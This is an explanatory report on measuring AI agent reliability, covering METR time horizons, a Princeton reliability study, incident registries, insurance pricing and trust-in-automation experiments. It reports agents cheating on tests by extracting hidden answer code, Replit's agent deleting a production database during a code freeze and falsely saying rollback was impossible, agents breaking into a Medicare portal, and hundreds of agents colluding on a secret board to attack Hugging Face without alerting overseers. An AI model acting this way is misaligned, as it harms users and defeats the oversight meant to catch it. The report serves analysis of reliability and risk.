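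The new curve doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's result either. With k at 0.6, which Ord considers typical of agents, the model's 80% horizon should be 44 minutes, but the measured value was 27. Matching that would take a k of about 0.48, yet Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents. Ord was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise.

The choice of curve matters most for work that requires high reliability. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon is about four minutes if its failure rate is constant, and about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton calculates that telling such curves apart at high reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's current set has 228.

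### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Hamilton found his result encouraging for long tasks because he took it to mean that an agent that got through the early part would be less likely to fail later. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it compares different tasks rather than the early and late parts of the same task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and nine hours on the rest. It completes 71% of one-hour tasks. At a single constant failure rate it would then complete about 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 27%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The agent's failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. A mixture of stronger and weaker contractors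 could also explain the low k for people.

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If an agent fails at a constant rate, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task is to succeed, even when some tasks are easier than others. If its failure rate falls during a task, two successes at one hour should be less common than one success at two hours, but in METR's data they are more common. Zhao's median estimate for the strongest models on METR's newer set is that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed about as often as one run of an 86-minute task.

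Zhao's preprint reports no clear evidence of a falling error rate for any model, and evidence of a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the newer data, the evidence of a rising rate disappears for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR timed people. Even where the rate appears to rise, the reason could be that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To settle the question, testers would have to run the same task at several lengths. AI assistants did much of the preprint's mathematics, though Zhao reports having checked it.

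An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that in repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. This pattern reduces what a company gains by letting an agent try again. Assuming the company can reliably recognise success, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75% if every run had an even chance, but only to 58% with GPT-5's pattern and even odds on the mixed third.

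### What counts as a failure

METR's results also depend on how it scores cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on its standard agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

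| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Under Ord's constant-rate formula, these horizons would mean that Sol fails 39%, 8% or 2% of eight-hour tasks. All three figures come from the same runs, much as the IIHS researchers could make Waymo look safer or more dangerous than human drivers by changing which crashes they included. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

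The standard rule seems right for measuring how often an agent will fail its users. A programmer who asks for working code and gets code that merely passes the test has not received what they asked for, and may not find out for some time. The rule may be too harsh as a measure of what the model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

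How testers check an answer can matter just as much. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The answer key can also be wrong. Researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test in which agents act as customer-service staff. If 1% of a test's answers were wrong, even a perfect agent would appear to fail about 1% of the time, so nobody could use that test to confirm that an agent is 99.9% reliable.

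### Longer tasks and human comparisons

METR has revised its measurements as agents have improved. In January METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated horizons for 14 models, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake, so horizons from different dates aren't strictly comparable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the horizons METR based on timed work.

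If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, doubling its time horizon would halve that rate. Cutting the rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability on a task of fixed length (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), would take 3.3 doublings. That is about two years at the original paper's doubling time of seven months, or one year at 3.6 months. The estimate has the same weaknesses as Ord's formula, but it suggests that each nine still takes a long time even when horizons grow very fast.

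METR's data also include a human benchmark, which people rarely mention. METR's contractors completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, and more than a fifth of those that take 12 hours, according to results that Ord reproduces from the original paper. GPT-5 reached a 50% success rate on longer tasks than the contractors did. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 was more reliable than a professional at work, because METR asked the contractors to finish as quickly as possible on projects they had never seen. People who know a project would probably fail less often.

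The November update tested models on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also assessed AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. The second result is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people the same staff would reject.

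Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He draws on data from inside OpenAI and Google, and says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR would accept part of this, since it describes its tasks as much cleaner than most real work and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day. METR's tasks are well specified and have checkable answers, so applying the same error rates to messier work would probably make agents look too reliable.

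### The Princeton reliability study

METR runs each task several times mainly to estimate one success rate. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton wanted to know what kinds of failures agents make. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

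| | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared outcomes, actions, the order of actions and costs | Agents often failed at tasks they had already completed |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time | Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but many stumbled over rewording |
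| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in each result | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but was often a poor guide to which results were wrong |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violations |

The score for consistency of outcomes on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

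Two agents can both succeed in 80% of all runs but differ in consistency. One completes the same four tasks in five every time and never completes the fifth, so its consistency is 1. The other fails one run in five on every task, so p = 0.8 and its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A manager can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but somebody has to check all of the second agent's work because it could fail at any task.

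*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, summarised the results of an earlier draft that covered 14 models. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Readers later found a mistake in the draft's account of how to calculate this score, so the range is best treated as approximate. Running each task only five times also inflates the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0%, but with five runs some tasks will look consistent by luck, and its average will be about 20%, not far below the lowest reported score.

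Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Discrimination is the ability to give correct results higher confidence than incorrect ones. In the earlier draft, most models discriminated no better than chance on one of the two tests. In the final version, discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had become worse in some of the newest models.

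The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and no other violations scores 0.99. If its other three scores averaged 0.70, giving safety equal weight in the average would raise its overall score to 0.77. The researchers therefore leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in safety as crossing a hard limit.

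Even the separate safety score can hide severe violations. An agent that commits the mildest violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the worst violation in 1% of tasks, because the scale counts the worst as only four times as bad as the mildest. Yet deleting a customer database could cost thousands of times as much as issuing a mistaken refund.

### Whether reliability lags accuracy

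Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy and only small ones in reliability. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They designed the reliability metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, which is reasonable if they want to measure something new. But the formula for outcome consistency can give an agent a lower score when it improves. If an agent goes from completing a task 10% of the time to 60%, its consistency on that task drops from 0.64 to 0.04.

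The overall score also had limited room to rise, because it is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. τ-bench's 26 tasks are too few to detect modest changes. A success rate of 70% on 26 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and running the same tasks five times narrows it only a little if agents tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

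If reliability lagged, METR's 80% horizons should grow more slowly than its 50% horizons, which provides a separate check. In the original paper, they grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 and 207 days. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, however, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27, which suggests that reliability did lag. This is only one pair of noisy measurements, but it is consistent with Naam's account of OpenAI's internal data.

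The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that newer agents have more realistic confidence on average and break fewer rules but are only slightly better at getting the same result when they repeat a task. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether the same is true of GPT-6 Astra.

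The researchers acknowledge that reliability might still be improving fast, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this because, like Karpathy, they think each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) will be as hard to achieve as the last.

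The study has no human benchmark. A customer-service worker might also approve a refund on Monday and refuse the same one on Thursday, and nobody has measured whether people would score better than 75% on these tasks. This would be hard to test because a person who gets the same request five times remembers the earlier ones. Testers could give each request to five different people, but the results would then reflect differences between people as well as each person's consistency.

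### The aviation target

The Princeton test has far too few tasks to check an agent against the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If an agent completed all 191 tasks without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its catastrophe rate at 3/191, or 1.6% per task. If each task were an hour's work, that limit would be about 16 million times the aviation target. Counting all five runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.3%, still about three million times the target.

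Testers would need three billion hours of operation without a catastrophe to support the target at 95% confidence. A company running 100,000 agents day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total, and would have to start again if a new model behaved differently.

Regulators in other industries assess risks before accidents happen. American nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and aviation regulators set explicit probabilities for different classes of failure. Doing the same for AI agents would require a fairly complete list of the ways they fail and a good idea of which failures occur together, as failures often do in agents built on the same model.

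Most agents don't need to meet an aircraft's standard, because few of their mistakes could kill anyone. For agents working alone where the stakes are high, Rabanser and colleagues suggest three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Confirming three nines would take about 3,000 independent tasks without an error, and confirming five would take about 300,000. The Princeton test was far smaller than either, but a company whose agents handle millions of requests could measure such rates if it recorded the tasks as well as the failures.

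## Real-world incidents involving AI agents, and how insurers price them

Companies that run AI agents could calculate error rates from their own logs, but outsiders mostly hear about the failures, through customers' posts, news stories and official disclosures. They rarely learn how many tasks went well. Insurers lack the same data but still have to price the risk of an agent's errors.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

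In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted his production database anyway. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), it also faked data.

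Lemkin then asked about restoring the database, and the agent wrongly replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. "The rollback did work", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The false reply could have been more expensive than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might never have tried to recover the data.

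Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund (SFist, 2025). The company's fixes included automatically separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

Estimates of the incident's severity depend on the record used. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", so a price based on it would include the value of the whole database. According to Lemkin's later posts, he got the database back, which would limit the loss to the disruption and the time he spent on recovery.

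We can't calculate an error rate from this case, because the report of one deletion doesn't include the exposure, meaning how much the agent was used. Even with a known exposure, a single event gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 expected events, a roughly 200-fold range. There may also have been other deletions. This one became public because Lemkin posted about it to a large audience, and a customer who quietly restored a database would have left no public record. Replit also changed its system afterwards, so a rate from before July 2025 wouldn't describe the agent its customers used later.

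### What a registry can count

Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports of agent-related events disclosed since 2022 and merged duplicates to get 487 records, including the Replit deletion. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of these records, and somebody suffered actual harm in 81 of those 336 (24%).

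The one-in-four figure mostly reflects how events came to light, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent's failure is to hurt someone. In the full registry, 202 records describe attacks seen in the wild or failures with no attacker, and 179 of those involved actual harm. The other 285 records come from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and only five of those involved harm. The overall share is 38%, but it would drop to 24% if researchers published another 285 demonstrations with the same results, without any change in the agents people use.

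The registry also shows harm in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for assistants that need a person's approval. This is weak evidence for requiring approval, because the approval group has only two records from the field, while the autonomous group has 33. Kumar and colleagues don't conclude that approval reduces harm. They say the registry can't yield failure rates at all, because nobody knows how much the agents were used, and that NASA says the same of its voluntary aviation reports. Federal crash reports for automated cars also lack usage data, though Waymo publishes its mileage.

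### Three records from 2026

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and notified the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

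One breach in billions of runs would be close to aviation's target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. But many of the runs probably never touched the open internet, and those runs shouldn't count as exposure because they couldn't have produced this error. The number of breaches is also uncertain. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had identified activity involving "several Australian government websites and services", without saying how many of those cases were breaches.

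*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records that agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. In ten of those runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
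| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The runs weren't independent. AISI says the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The uncertainty around the 8% is therefore wider than the 95% interval for independent runs, which would be roughly 4% to 15%. By the rule of three, the combined rate for the other five models could still be as high as about 7%.

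The test conditions also make the 8% a poor guide to ordinary use, and they were probably harsher than those an office agent would face. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope.

The third record comes from the same month. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very difficult cybersecurity test, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That is 58% of the agents in contact with each other, or 1.4% of all the agents if OpenAI ran 50,000. The registry would count the attack as one incident in one test, because its rules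 give a campaign a single record however many agents take part.

### When copies fail together

The 700 agents are hard to count because they didn't fail independently. They faced the same test and read each other's messages, and one of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Engineers call this correlated failure. It can happen because copies of a model share weaknesses, or because one agent's behaviour changes what the others do. The Hugging Face attack seems to have involved both.

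Suppose that each of n agents fails with probability p, and that the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is still np, but it makes the actual number vary much more around that average. It also makes large tests less informative, because a test of n agents with correlation ρ estimates p only as precisely as a test of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to about 92.

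Correlation also makes agents less likely to catch one another. According to Axios, investigators found that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and that none did. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, the probability that none would do so was 0.99^1200, or about 1 in 170,000. So either the chance was far below 1% for every agent, or the agents' failures to report were correlated. In both cases, adding more agents of the same kind as monitors would have helped very little.

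Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, notes that the 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to isolate them. A tester would have been wrong to assume that these sandboxes made the runs independent. The AISI runs had a milder form of the same problem, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

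A fleet of identical cars shares some of this weakness, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection at once. But a crash usually also requires something local, such as another driver running a red light, and one car's crash doesn't make the next car more likely to crash. Most of Waymo's recorded miles are spread over many streets and thousands of hours, so a single local problem affects only a small part of them.

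Pan and colleagues found that the variance of Waymo's test disengagements was about twice what a Poisson model implies. If Waymo's injury crashes clumped as much, the interval around the 82% reduction in those crashes would widen from 79–85% to about 78–86%. The comparison with human drivers in ordinary traffic therefore holds even with a fair amount of correlation between crashes. It doesn't cover the risk of a faulty software update reaching every car overnight, because past miles contain no exposure to such an update.

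Office agents have less protection of this kind. A company may give thousands of copies the same instructions in the same minute, and the copies can act faster than anyone can review their work. An error rate per task averages over good and bad days, but when agents tend to fail together, the bad days may account for most of the harm.

### What an incident report would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need to work out why an agent failed. An incident report should give the exact model and system version, list the tools the agent could use, and include activity logs with sensitive details removed. Developers should keep the full logs, including the agent's written reasoning, for investigators who ask. Public incident databases rarely have any of this information because they depend on news stories and voluntary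 reports.

Ezell and colleagues want to explain incidents rather than measure how often they happen, and even a report that fully met their standard wouldn't provide a rate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) likewise treats preventing future incidents as the main goal of analysis. Prevention doesn't always require a rate. For example, Replit could separate its databases after one deletion without knowing how often such deletions happened.

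Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks the agents performed or hours they worked, broken down by model version and by what the agents had permission to do. A deletion rate, for example, should count only sessions in which the agent could delete something. The developer would have to report every event above a stated severity threshold, including those its customers never noticed, and group together failures that came from a single cause. It wouldn't have to publish anyone's private data, because totals are enough to measure how much the agents were used.

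How long companies keep logs limits what they can count. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if it detected a violation. If an agent had done something similar under a 30-day policy and nobody had flagged it, the log would have been deleted before a review like OpenAI's. A company could still preserve its exposure data by saving a daily count of tasks before deleting the logs.

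Laws have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but not of exposure, meaning how much the systems are used. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would have included the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

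These laws are meant to alert officials to individual serious events. Reports in California cover the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state's definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an incident like Replit's would fall far below the threshold. Regulators could have a reliable list of the worst events and still not know whether agents were getting safer, because the number of events will probably rise as people use agents more.

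### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Most insurance that now applies to AI errors wasn't written with AI in mind. A company's ordinary policy may neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Insurers have started to close this gap by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover a business against claims of injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each form excludes.

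| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents, and some insurers want broader exclusions of their own. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley asked regulators to let it exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG made a similar request but said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that such exclusions would be a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in keeping their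 cover broad.

The general liability exclusions have limited effect on office agents, because an agent that deletes a client's records or pays the wrong supplier usually hasn't injured anyone or damaged physical property. The business would instead claim on its cyber policy or its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services. National Law Review's *Client Alert* warns that insurers are adding exclusions and lower limits for AI to those policies too. Accidents involving autonomous vehicles, by contrast, often fit naturally within existing liability insurance, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026).

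A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy with limits of up to $50 million. Two newer firms with links to the Lloyd's of London market, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, specialise in AI risks. Founder Shield, a broker, adds "AI malfunction and hallucination" to policies for professional services. In Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla describes a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

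These policies are small compared with what the largest developers might owe. The head of Testudo says that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

After the Hugging Face attack, the victim was probably better placed to claim on its insurance than the company whose agents carried out the attack. According to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or software was responsible. The agents' operator can't assume that its own cyber policy covers harm to others. Its errors-and-omissions policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, which may be hard to establish when an agent did something nobody asked it to do.

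### How underwriters estimate the risk

Car insurers can set prices from long records of claims, and Swiss Re's study used claims in a similar way to assess Waymo's risk over 25 million driverless miles. Insurers of AI agents have hardly any claims data, so they often use simulated tasks to estimate how likely errors are. Newsmax reports that Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities before covering it, and checks whether the customer manages risk according to international standards. Armilla declines to cover anything connected with medical diagnosis or mental health.

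Unlike incident reports, tests show how many tasks an agent attempted, so an insurer can use them to estimate an error rate. But pricing a rare error takes a great deal of testing. In an invented example, a company's agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, and a serious error costs $10,000. The insurer runs 3,000 test tasks and sees no serious errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be anywhere from close to zero to 1 in 1,000. At the higher rate, the agent would make 100 serious errors a year, costing $1 million. The insurer has to charge for some of that uncertainty, and the tests may also not resemble the customer's work.

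The cost of an error is just as hard to estimate. aicentral describes a case in which Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. In another, a Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google, alleging that an AI search summary described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. A tester counting false statements would count one in each case, although the first cost Air Canada a discount and the second could cost Google far more.

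Correlated failure is a bigger threat to insurers than any single claim. An insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI error, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If the companies all rely on the same model and suffer the loss together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs access to about 50 times as much money. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried about one faulty model producing thousands of claims at once.

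### Comparing errors by what they cost

Expected loss is a way to compare tasks that fail at very different rates. The table compares two invented office jobs with a five-mile Waymo trip, using Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and assumed costs for all three.

| Task and error | Chance of error | Cost of one error | Expected loss per task | Break-even price of a check that catches 90% |
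|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering an invoice with the wrong amount | 1 in 50 | $20 | $0.40 | $0.36 |
| Deleting a live database during maintenance | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| An injury crash on a robotaxi trip | 1 in 300,000 | $100,000 | $0.33 | $0.30 |

The invoice agent makes errors 200 times as often as the maintenance agent but loses far less money per task. Its expected loss is about the same as that of the robotaxi, which fails 6,000 times less often. Ranking the three by error rate alone would put the robotaxi first and the invoice agent a distant last.

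The last column shows how much a company should be willing to pay for human checking. If the chance of an error is p, its cost is L and the checker catches a share c of errors, the check saves c × p × L on average. For a reviewer who costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, that covers about 22 seconds per invoice and nine minutes per maintenance job. A five-mile trip takes ten minutes at 30 mph, so a safety driver at the same wage would cost $10 and save 30 cents. The driver would be worth the cost only if an average injury crash cost more than about $3.3 million.

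Assuming that a reviewer catches 90% of errors is optimistic. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If the reviewer catches errors at that rate, checking a maintenance job is worth $1.36, or 82 seconds of the reviewer's time.

A company can usually do better by checking fewer things more carefully. If only one maintenance job in 20 includes a command that could delete the database, the expected loss is $200 for each of those jobs and zero for the rest. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors could then spend up to three hours on each risky job. It may be cheaper still to reduce the damage. If a tested backup cuts the cost of a deletion from $100,000 to $2,000, the expected loss falls to 20 cents per job, half the expected loss per invoice, even though the agent is as error-prone as before. Replit's rollback feature similarly reduced the damage for Lemkin.

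### Where money is a poor measure

The robotaxi's place in the table depends on the $100,000 assigned to an average injury crash, and some of those crashes could be fatal. Governments put a money value on lives when they decide which roads to improve, but the value depends heavily on the method. A calculation based on lost earnings would assign almost no value to a retired person's death. People who agree on every crash rate can therefore still disagree about the expected loss.

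Privacy has no obvious price either. In 2022, attackers exposed personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million customers of the Australian insurer Medibank. At $1 a person, the harm would be about $10 million, and at $1,000 a person, it would be nearly $10 billion. Compensation can't make people's medical histories private again. The harm would be just as hard to price if an AI agent exposed similar records.

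The break-even calculation also changes when somebody else bears part of the loss. Suppose deleting the database costs the agent's operator only $2,000 and its clients the other $98,000. An operator that considered only its own losses would pay at most 18 cents for a check worth $9 to the operator and clients combined. Liability law can make the operator cover the clients' losses, if the clients can prove their case and the operator or its insurer can pay.

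The expected loss from a very rare disaster may be little more than a guess. A $10 billion disaster has an expected loss of $10,000 per task if it happens once in a million tasks, and $1,000 if it happens once in ten million. Distinguishing those two rates would take millions of independent tasks. An insurer can cap what it pays, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage. If a company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $1 million a year. A policy with a $50 million limit covers $50,000 of that, and the rest falls on the company or, if it goes bankrupt, on the people it harmed.

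## Laboratory experiments on how trust in machines changes

People tend to watch a machine less closely once they trust it, which is a problem when their job is to check its work. Crash records and incident reports can't show how this trust forms, so psychologists study it in the laboratory, where they control when the machine fails and can compare people's trust with the machine's true error rate.

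### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the early work used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. The operator has to heat the milk enough to make it safe without overheating it, and can run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. In 1992, Lee and Moray introduced faults into the simulation and asked operators to rate their trust as they worked. Trust fell when a fault appeared, then recovered slowly even while the fault persisted, probably because operators learned to work around it.

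Lee and Moray described these changes with an equation they called a "trust transfer function". In this equation, trust depends on its previous level, how well the plant is running and whether a fault has just occurred. A fault therefore keeps trust down for a while, and a single good run doesn't restore it.

Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand, and manual control when the reverse was true. John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tracked operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence through four experiments on the same plant. If this is right, people can come to rely more on a machine without any change in the machine or their trust in it, for instance because they have lost practice at doing the work themselves.

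Muir and Moray used a similar plant in experiments published in 1996. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators were therefore reacting to the error itself, not to any harm it did. They used the equipment they trusted and monitored it less, and they took over the equipment they distrusted.

Muir and Moray also reported that trust starts as faith in the machine, then comes to depend on how dependable it seems, and finally on how predictable it is. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as a failed replication.

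### Complacency

If people watch trusted machines less, they should miss more of the machines' failures. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Each person tracked a target with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while an automatic system monitored four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. The system corrected most of these malfunctions, and the person had ten seconds to catch each one it missed. Everyone knew the system wasn't completely reliable.

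For one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) in each block for half of these people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the other group, the system alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The average number of failures was therefore the same in both groups, and only the consistency differed.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. In every later block, people with the alternating system caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with the constant system stayed low. During the last 20 minutes, the automatic system stopped working altogether. The constant group then improved but never matched the alternating group. Tiredness can't explain the gap, because both groups worked for the same two hours.

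People whose system missed seven malfunctions in every block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose system missed two. Each subgroup probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that people can become complacent about a mediocre system if its performance is steady.

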